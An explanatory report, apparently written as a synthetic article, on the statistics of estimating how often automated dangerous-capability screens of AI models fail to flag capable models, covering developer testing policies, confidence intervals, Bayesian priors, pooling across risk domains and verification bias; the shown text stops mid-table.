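# Estimating how often cheap AI capability tests miss dangerous capabilities

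## Cheap screens, deep evaluations and missed capabilities

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. They worry most about abilities such as helping a person with little training make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction. Each company's policy sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. A *capable* model is one that is at or above the threshold, whatever its test results.

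Most of this testing is cheap. A computer gives the model questions or tasks, scores the answers and compares the score with a cutoff. An automated test used to decide whether a model may be capable is a *screen*, and a model that scores at or above the cutoff is *flagged*. A few models also go through a *deep evaluation*, which takes one of two forms. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model and judge how much dangerous help it gives. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who can use the model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet.

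A model with dangerous capabilities may pass the screen and then be released without the safeguards it needs. Estimating how often this happens requires models with results from both the screen and the deep evaluation, and there are few of them.

### Why developers test in two stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, sets out the two stages. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Computers can't score that directly, so OpenAI runs "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability, each with an "indicative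 threshold" that the company sets in advance. "Deep Dives", which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations, provide further evidence on whether the automated results are right.

Every covered model takes the automated tests before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. A capable model with low scores could therefore leave the process without a deep dive.

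*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the policy, gives the pace of releases as the reason for this design. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests could keep up while experts checked that those tests measured the right things. The framework was still in use in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though the company planned to revise it.

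Microsoft uses a similar but more indirect screen. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it first runs benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it regards as precursors of dangerous ones. Only models that show frontier-level ability go on to a "deeper capability assessment". Microsoft builds many models for speed and efficiency, and it wants to reserve closer inspection for those that warrant it.

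Deep evaluations require far more resources than cheap screens. When the security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on hacking challenges, the average computing cost per solved challenge ranged from $5.90 to $32.80, depending on the type of challenge and excluding the labour of writing it, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). For the trial in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by contrast, the organisers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks of laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such experiments are hard to execute well and can take months to plan and run. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates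 AI models, drew lessons from a biology trial and named skilled staff, especially for operations, as the main shortage. It also judged that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and proposed a separate series of trials to validate benchmarks, ideally every six months.

Automated tests, red teaming and uplift trials also measure different things. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds automated tests broad and reproducible but poor at modelling the back-and-forth of real misuse. Red teaming captures more of that exchange, but its results depend on the experts involved and their resources. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it. This comes closest to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold in biology, though the choice of participants, tasks and time limit can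 change the result.

A case from 2026 shows the stages working together. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI suspected that some of the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra also far outperformed its predecessor. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had met the Critical threshold.

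### Four outcomes and the rates they define

Each model falls into one of four cells, depending on its screen result and whether it actually has the dangerous capability. The letters stand for the number of models in each cell.

| | Capable | Not capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | *a* (correct flag) | *b* (false alarm) |
| **Not flagged** | *c* (missed capability) | *d* (correct clearance) |

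Several rates follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of capable models that the screen flags.
- False-negative rate = *c* / (*a* + *c*), the share of capable models that the screen fails to flag. It equals one minus sensitivity.
- False omission rate = *c* / (*c* + *d*), the share of unflagged models that are in fact capable.
- False-positive rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of models below the threshold that the screen flags anyway.
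- Precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of flagged models that are capable.

OpenAI states its aim as tests with "high precision and high recall", and recall is another name for sensitivity.

The false-negative rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse, because both have the missed models, *c*, on top. They divide by different groups. Let *p* be the share of all models that are capable, *m* the false-negative rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

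false omission rate = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The false omission rate, unlike the false-negative rate, depends on how common capable models are. Suppose a screen misses 20% of capable models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and evaluators apply it to two groups of 200 models.

| | Few capable models | Many capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models | 10 | 160 |
| Capable models missed (*c*) | 2 | 32 |
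| Correct clearances (*d*) | 171 | 36 |
| False-negative rate | 2/10 = 20% | 32/160 = 20% |
| False omission rate | 2/173 = 1.2% | 32/68 = 47% |

An unflagged model is almost certainly below the threshold in the left-hand group but has about an even chance of being above it in the right-hand group, although the screen and its false-negative rate are the same. As AI improves and more new models are capable, a low score therefore becomes weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, even if the test hasn't changed. In practice the false-negative rate would shift too, since a model far above the threshold is easier to flag than one barely over it. A committee deciding about one unflagged model needs the false omission rate, while the false-negative rate is the one to use for judging how well the screen catches capable models.

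Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a missed capability can lead to dangerous decisions, while an overly strict test can hold back useful models and erode trust in testing. With less trust in testing, people may discount the warning when a real risk appears.

### One rate for one screen

A false-negative rate applies to a specific screen with a specific cutoff, checked against a specific capability threshold, under a specific rule for combining sub-tests. Changing any of these can change the rate, so "automated testing" as a whole has no single false-negative rate.

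A screen's false-negative rate depends on its cutoff and on the capability threshold it is meant to detect. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among twelve PhD-level experts. A lower cutoff, such as the median expert's score, would flag the same models or more, so the false-negative rate could only fall or stay the same, while false alarms could only rise or stay the same. A screen that catches nearly every model at the High capability level may be useless for telling High from Critical, because every model near the frontier scores above its cutoff.

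Screens also change quickly. Between April and December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of simulated networks for its models to attack, enlarged it several times and rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles. Microsoft includes a benchmark in its screen only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so it must drop benchmarks as models improve. Results from last year's version of a screen are therefore weak evidence about this year's unless someone can show that the two versions flag the same models.

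The rule for combining sub-tests gets less attention than the cutoff but can matter more. Suppose a screen has three sub-tests. A developer can flag a model that passes any of them, or only a model that passes all three. Every model that passes all three also passes at least one, so the "any" rule flags every capable model that the "all" rule flags, and possibly others.

The gain depends on whether the sub-tests give wrong results for the same models. In a simple example, 80% of capable models and 10% of the rest pass each sub-test, and within each group, passing one sub-test doesn't change the chance of passing another.

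| Flag the model if it passes | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any sub-test | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Suppose a capable model has a 20% chance of failing each of three sub-tests, and the failures are independent. The "any" rule, which flags a model that passes at least one sub-test, would miss 0.8% of capable models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The "all" rule, which flags only models that pass all three, would miss 48.8% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real sub-tests overlap, so their failures are not independent. If the same 20% of capable models failed every sub-test, both rules would miss 20%. If no capable model failed more than one, the "any" rule would miss none and the "all" rule would miss 60%.

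OpenAI has used something close to the "all" rule in cybersecurity. In December 2025, it assessed GPT-5.2-Codex with hacking puzzles, a benchmark of flaws in web applications and the simulated networks, and described excelling on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The model was not consistent enough on the web-application benchmark, and OpenAI concluded that it was not High. OpenAI's reason for the rule was that, in its analysis, each past cyber incident with severe harm had required three skills together: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently. If that is right, a model lacking one of these skills is truly below the threshold.

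The weak point is the assumption that a model with a skill will pass the sub-test for it. A capable model can fail, so Gekker and colleagues recommend overlapping tests. OpenAI's results may include an example. The company called GPT-5.2-Codex the most cyber-capable model it had deployed, yet the model failed all sixteen attempts at each of two network scenarios that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved. Two months later, OpenAI treated its next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, although it had no definitive evidence of it.

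GPT-5.2-Codex beat the median expert on a set of virology questions but scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. With those medians as cutoffs, a rule that flags a model for passing any test would flag GPT-5.2-Codex, while a rule that flags a model only for passing all tests would clear it. OpenAI treats the model as High capability in biology.

The "any" rule, or something near it, seems the better default for a first stage, because a deep evaluation can correct a false alarm, while a model that the screen clears may never get a deep evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer statement of the company's practice, says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. How well a test can rule out a capability depends on its false-negative rate. The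 supply of deep evaluations limits the "any" rule, since a developer that flags a quarter of its harmless models has to find experts to examine them.

### An invented example with twelve model generations

In this invented example, a developer screens twelve *model generations* in one risk domain, using the same screen and cutoff for all of them. A model generation is one released model or a family of closely related models. A family counts once because near-copies tend to pass and fail the same tests. The screen flags eight generations and leaves four unflagged. The developer then *verifies* six of the twelve, which means giving each a deep evaluation.

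| Screen result | Found capable | Found not capable | Never verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The six verified generations are *paired evaluations*, meaning each has a screen result and a deep evaluation result in the same domain. The deep evaluation found four capable generations, and the screen had flagged all four, so the observed false-negative rate is 0/4. The observed false omission rate is 0/1, because only one of the four unflagged generations had a deep evaluation. This tends to happen when developers reserve deep evaluations for models they already suspect. Any of the other three unflagged generations could be a miss.

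### Missed by whose standard?

Even a complete table would leave it unclear what counts as a miss. The deep evaluation serves here as the *reference standard*, the result that counts as the truth when someone checks a screen. A miss could mean that the screen clears a model that the deep evaluation would find capable, or that it clears a model that could do serious damage in the world. People confuse these two meanings, and the miss rates can be very different.

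Suppose that ten models have a dangerous capability and the deep evaluation detects it in eight of them. The screen flags seven of those eight and neither of the other two. Its false-negative rate is 12.5% when measured against the deep evaluation, but its true rate is 30%, because it missed three of the ten capable models. The measured rate can also be too high. If the screen had also flagged the two models that the deep evaluation missed, its true false-negative rate would be 10%, and those two correct flags would look like false alarms.

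Deep evaluations can err for many reasons, including inadequate *elicitation* (the prompting, tools and training that bring out what a model can do). OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model. Uplift trials are also limited to the conditions they test. Active Site found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks needed to synthesise a virus. This result applies to novices with those models and eight weeks in a laboratory, and leaves open what a trained biologist, or a novice with a later model, could do. With enough paired evaluations, one can directly estimate how often a cheap screen misses capabilities that a deep evaluation finds. Estimating how often it misses capabilities that models actually have also requires knowing, or assuming, how often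 the deep evaluation is wrong.

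## What a handful of pairs can show: exact intervals and Bayesian estimates

Assuming that the deep evaluation is always right and that the verified capable models are a fair sample of all capable models isolates the uncertainty that comes from small numbers. In practice, developers' choices about which models to verify can make the sample unfair. In the example with twelve model generations, the screen flagged all four that the deep evaluation found capable. The sample size is four, not six or twelve, because the two verified generations that were not capable can't show how often the screen misses capable ones.

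### No misses among four

Let *m* be the screen's false-negative rate. If the results for different models are independent, the chance that the screen flags all *n* capable models is (1 − *m*)^*n*. A screen that misses 20% of capable models would flag four out of four 41% of the time, and one that misses half would do so 6% of the time.

The usual upper bound is the rate at which a record with no misses would have had only a 5% chance:

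(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For four models this gives 53%, so at 95% confidence the developer can't rule out that the screen misses half of all capable models.

For larger samples, the *rule of three* approximates the bound as 3/*n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 1 − *e*^(−3/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With very few models, the rule gives bounds that are far too high or even above 100%.

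| Capable models, all flagged | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |

Ruling out a false-negative rate of 10% therefore takes 29 capable models without a miss, about seven times as many as in the example. Ruling out 5% takes 59. Even a screen with a true false-negative rate of 5% would flag all 29 only 23% of the time. With one miss, the developer would need 46 capable models in total to rule out a 10% rate, and with two misses, 61.

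According to the CDC guide *Reliability of Estimates*, the US National Center for Health Statistics suppresses any proportion based on a sample smaller than 30, so it would not publish a percentage from four observations. AI developers can't follow that rule because they have to make release decisions long before they have 30 capable generations, but they can report the bound next to the observed rate.

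The same formula gives an upper bound of 95% for the false omission rate, which was 0/1 in the example. That single result is therefore almost no evidence about how often an unflagged model is capable.

### Intervals when there are misses

The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to records with misses. Suppose the screen misses *x* of *n* capable models. The upper limit is the miss rate at which *x* or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more misses would have a 2.5% chance. Someone who only wants to know how bad the screen might be can instead use a one-sided upper limit, which is lower because it is the rate at which *x* or fewer misses would have a 5% chance. For 0/4, the two-sided upper limit is 60% and the one-sided limit is 53%.

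| Misses | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% | 53% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% | 75% |
| 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% | 90% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 39% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | 51% |

A single miss among four models raises the one-sided bound from 53% to 75%. An error in one deep evaluation, or a dispute about whether one model was capable, could therefore change the result a great deal.

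The confidence interval formula in most introductory textbooks fails for samples like these. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, but the estimated standard error is zero when the observed rate is zero, so the interval for 0/4 runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn AI evaluators against this method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about large samples. In their small-sample simulations, it usually produced error bars that were too narrow.

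Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, doesn't help either, because every resample of four flagged models contains four flagged models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested interval methods on sets of 15 pass-or-fail results. Standard bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval, an approximate method that works much better in small samples.

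The Wilson interval for 0/4 runs from 0% to 49%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0% to 60%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". It guarantees that at least 95% of intervals contain the true rate, but the actual share can be much higher, so the intervals are longer than necessary. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. With dangerous capabilities, a bound that is too low seems worse than one that is too high, which is a reason to accept the longer interval. In either case, the difference between 49% and 60% should not determine whether a developer is reassured.

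### The Bayesian version, step by step

The 95% in a 95% confidence bound of 53% describes how often the method would give a correct bound over many repetitions, not the probability that the false-negative rate is below 53%. Putting a probability on the rate itself requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes what one believes about the rate before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data at each possible rate and rescales the result so that it totals one. This gives the *posterior*, which describes what to believe after seeing the data.

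A beta distribution is a convenient prior for a miss rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *m*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *m*)^(*b* − 1) and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *x* misses among *n* capable models, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), so the prior works like an earlier record of *a* misses and *b* correct flags. Statisticians call a beta prior combined with such counts a beta-binomial model.

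The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. For the example, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The prior density is 1 at every rate.
2. The probability of four flags out of four is (1 − *m*)^4.
3. The area under (1 − *m*)^4 between 0 and 1 is 1/5, so the posterior density is 5(1 − *m*)^4, which is Beta(1, 5).
4. The posterior mean is 1/6, or 17%. This is also the probability that the screen will miss the next capable model.
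5. The 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Given this prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 45%.

Unlike a confidence bound, the posterior also gives the probability that the miss rate exceeds a given value. The probability that the screen misses more than a fifth of capable models, for example, is 0.8^5, or 33%.

Another common default is the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. With the same data it gives a mean of 10% and a 95th percentile of 36%. Both priors are meant to add little information, yet the probability that the rate is below 10% is 41% with the uniform prior and 66% with the Jeffreys prior. The answers differ even more with priors based on real opinions about the rate.

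| Prior | Mean before the data | Mean after 0 of 4 | 95th percentile after 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 19), confident in the screen | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Beta(2, 8), expects some misses | 20% | 14% | 32% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| Beta(3, 3), doubtful of the screen | 50% | 30% | 55% |

Someone who starts with a Beta(1, 19) prior expects a miss rate of 5%, and the results from the four models lower that estimate only to 4%. The low final estimate therefore mostly reflects the prior rather than the screen's performance.

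### Where an informed prior could come from

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that no prior is neutral when an event has never occurred in the data. The common defaults give different answers, and the uniform prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for the paper's example of a rare reaction to an injected contrast agent. The paper recommends basing the prior on whatever real information exists. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout and are warier of informed ones, because the information is often unavailable or unreliable and the choice can be arbitrary.

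Rates above 50% are more plausible for AI screens than for drug reactions. For example, a screen that requires a pass on every sub-test can miss about half of capable models. The uniform prior is therefore a defensible starting point here, if the developer also reports the estimates under other reasonable priors.

Results from an earlier version of the same screen could provide a better-informed prior. If that version flagged six out of six capable models, and the developer counts this record at half weight because the test has changed, the uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 4). The four new results then update it to Beta(1, 8), which has a mean of 11% and a 95th percentile of 31%. The half weight is a judgement, and giving the old record full weight would produce a lower estimate.

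The prior can also come from expert opinion. Winkler and colleagues suggest asking for the expected rate and for a high value that the rate is unlikely to exceed, then fitting a beta distribution to the answers. An expert who expects 20% and is 95% sure that the rate is below 43% has roughly a Beta(2, 8) prior. With several experts, a Delphi process, in which people revise their estimates after seeing those of others, can produce a group answer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Delphi processes with human experts and language models for its risk estimates. A similar process could be used to estimate the miss rates of screens, but if the experts have seen very few misses confirmed or ruled out, their estimates may not be much more informative than the uniform prior.

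Developers also have an interest in a low estimate. Fixing the prior before the deep evaluations begin would at least stop them from choosing it to suit the results.

### The mean or the upper bound?

Using the upper bound in a further calculation can make a risk look smaller, even though reporting the bound seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. When they used the mean of a posterior based on expert advice, it was 5.3%. The bound gave the lower probability because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be false.

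The same thing can happen with AI screens. Suppose that one new model in ten is capable and that the screen wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table compares the mean and 95th percentile of the posterior from a uniform prior.

| False-negative rate used | Chance that an unflagged model is capable | Chance that a flagged model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, 17% | 2% | 48% |
| 95th percentile, 45% | 5% | 38% |

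The higher miss rate makes an unflagged model look more dangerous and a flagged model look less so. The committee should use the mean to calculate the probability that a particular model is capable. The upper percentile is better for deciding whether the screen needs more validation.

### Borrowing from other risk domains

Developers test for several kinds of dangerous capability, so they may be able to combine the evidence. Suppose a developer's screens missed none of four capable models in biology, one of five in cybersecurity and none of two in AI research. Pooling the results gives a miss rate of 1/11, or 9%, but hides any real differences between the screens. Estimating each domain separately gives 0%, 20% and 0%, which are very unstable estimates.

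*Partial pooling* is a compromise. A *hierarchical model* gives each domain its own false-negative rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution. If that distribution is a beta with mean *μ* and strength *κ* (the sum of its two parameters), the estimate for a domain with *x* misses among *n* capable models is

(*κμ* + *x*) / (*κ* + *n*).

In effect, each domain's estimate includes *κ* extra models, which the screen missed at the average rate. The more alike the domains are, the larger *κ* is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies statistical models of this kind to AI evaluations and finds that the estimates are more stable than those from complete pooling or no pooling, particularly when the groups differ in size.

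The difficulty is finding out how much the true rates vary between domains. The columns of the next table differ only in this variation, and the average rate is 10% in all of them.

| | Misses | Wide spread (*κ* = 2) | Moderate spread (*κ* = 10) | Narrow spread (*κ* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between domains | | 17 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| Biology | 0 of 4 | 3% | 7% | 10% |
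| Cybersecurity | 1 of 5 | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| AI research | 0 of 2 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Probability of these counts | | 8% | 14% | 17% |

The biology estimate is three times as high with a narrow spread as with a wide one. But the observed counts are only about twice as likely under the narrow spread, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. The spread has to be estimated from only three noisy rates, one for each domain.

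*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows the same problem with data on coaching for a school admissions test. With eight schools, a uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools gave sensible results. With only the first three, the posterior had a long tail of unrealistically high values. Overestimating the spread makes the model pool the schools' data too little. For fewer than about five groups, Gelman recommends a prior that gently discourages extreme values. The results are then more sensible, but much of the information about the spread comes from the prior.

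Hierarchical models work better where each group contains more data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analysed Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 novices with models that treated the five laboratory tasks separately and models that partially pooled them. Cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting, favoured a partially pooled model. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute built HiBayES, a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. Neither approach can increase the number of risk domains. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) uses a general-knowledge benchmark with a similarly small number of subject domains, four, and treats them as fixed categories to avoid estimating a distribution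 from so few.

Partial pooling also assumes that nobody knows in advance which domain's screen is better, which is doubtful here. A cybersecurity screen can have the model carry out an attack on a test network, while a biology screen often relies on written questions about laboratory work. A good record in cybersecurity may therefore be a poor reason to lower the estimate for biology. With three or four domains, it seems best to report each separately first, then show the pooled estimates under several assumptions about how much the domains differ.

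### Successive models are not independent

The calculations so far treat each capable generation as an independent trial of the screen. But successive models from one developer share training data, methods and engineers, and the developer usually tests them in similar ways. If the screen catches one, it will probably catch the next for the same reasons. Counting a family of near-copies as one generation removes only the most obvious repetition.

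Two studies give some idea of how strongly models' results are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, at least roughly double the baseline. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines 17 models that process images and text. The correlation between their results on individual questions averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

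Using several developers' models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The evidence on whether errors are more correlated within model families is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimation and found strongly correlated errors overall, but no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

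These correlations describe whether models fail the same questions. They make dependence between generations plausible, but we can't insert 0.67 directly into a calculation about missed capabilities, because it doesn't measure whether a screen gives wrong verdicts on the same models.

A standard correction replaces the number of models, *n*, with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent models that would give the same information. If every pair of results has correlation *ρ*, the effective sample size is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. Putting this into the formula for zero misses gives the following bounds for four capable models.

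| Correlation | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 62% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

If the four generations provide only as much information as two independent ones, the bound rises from 53% to 78%. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean rises from 17% to 25% and the 95th percentile from 45% to 63%. Treating four generations as two is a reasonable approximation, since a beta-binomial model in which each developer's line of models has its own miss rate gives a bound of 76% for the same correlation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of this type for clustered test questions. In their simulations of such questions, it was the only method that remained reliable at every sample size.

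CDC's guide uses the same substitution for health surveys, where people from the same area tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians can normally estimate the effective sample size from the data. With no misses they can't, because every result is the same and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The health statistics standard then has them use the plain sample size and mark the estimate for review, according to a presentation at FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methods. For AI screens, using the plain sample size means taking the 53% bound, the most optimistic in the table. Four flags out of four can't show whether the models are independent or nearly identical, so the correlation has to be estimated from other evidence or assumed.

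How much to discount the record also depends on which models the estimate is for. Suppose that screens miss 30% of capable models on average across developers, and that results within one developer's line of models have a correlation of 1/3. After a screen catches four capable models in one line without a miss, the chance that it misses the next capable model in that line falls to 10%, but the chance for another developer's model is still 30%. A new training method or a redesigned screen could move the chance for the first developer's next model back toward 30%.

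## How the choice of models for deep evaluation distorts the rate

The bounds and posteriors for the example with twelve model generations assume that the verified capable models are a fair sample of all capable models. Developers' own documents show that they are not, because developers run deep evaluations mainly on the strongest models.

### Who gets a deep evaluation

Until February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a numerical rule to decide which models to examine closely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided testing into a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment. The preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if its results on automated tests had improved as much as they would with at least four times the training compute,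 or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Models that met it needed a comprehensive assessment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order one at any time. Other models needed no further testing.

A comprehensive assessment had to provide strong evidence that a model lacked the dangerous skills, though the policy's criteria did not mention uplift trials. The rule was based on how far a model had advanced beyond its predecessor, not on how close it was to the capability threshold. If the last assessed model was just below the threshold, a successor with a threefold improvement could cross it without triggering the rule. The policy partly covered this case by letting the officer limit further training after such a close result.

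Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, introduced Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's announcement (2026), these appear every three to six months and assess the overall risk from the company's models, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic must analyse a new model separately if it is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. Version 3.3, in May, refined the approach to such updates between reports, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

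Anthropic describes its current practice on deep evaluations in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it may omit uplift trials and other high-effort work for models that do not advance the frontier, because "they are unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 count as one generation because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that generation did receive expert red teaming and uplift trials.

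Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports only automated tests for biological risk, on the grounds that the model did not push the frontier. This was fairly clear, since Sonnet 5 trailed Anthropic's larger models on almost all general benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives the same reason for reporting only automated tests, although Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten the frontier model, Mythos 5, on the automated biology tests.

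Anthropic based its view that Mythos 5 was still stronger partly on a small experiment. It asked each model to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run, after giving up on the requirement to avoid the second protein, and nothing in the other. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale. The decision to skip deep evaluation of Opus 5 therefore depended on information from outside the automated tests.

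OpenAI leaves more to the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, which decides when to ask for a deep dive. Its framework covers a new deployment only if the deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not already address. A smaller model distilled from one that OpenAI judged to be below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Some models may therefore never enter a table of screen results.

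### How selective verification hides misses

Medical researchers have long called this problem *verification bias*. Men usually have a prostate biopsy only if a blood test gives a high reading, so doctors know little about how many men with low readings have cancer.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 get an abnormal result and 400 a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 of the people with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of those with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the people biopsied, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But the 40 people represent all 400 with normal scans, so that group probably contains about 50 cancers. Correcting for the missing biopsies raises the scan's estimated false-negative rate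 to 43%.

AI developers could face a more extreme version of this problem. If a developer verifies only flagged models, it can't observe a miss. If it finds four capable models, all four will have been flagged, whether the screen misses 1% of capable models or 90%. The results therefore have the same probability under every false-negative rate, and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. The upper bound on the rate would also be 100%, rather than the 53% calculated for four models without a miss.

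Most developers' practice probably lies between this extreme and fair sampling. Let *r* be the chance that an unflagged capable model gets a deep evaluation, divided by the chance for a flagged capable model. If the screen's true false-negative rate is *m*, the expected share of misses among verified capable models is

*rm* / (*rm* + 1 − *m*).

The next table shows how *r* affects the apparent rate and the bound from four capable models without a miss.

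| Relative chance of verification, *r* | Apparent rate if the true rate is 30% | 95% upper bound after 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair sample) | 30% | 53% |
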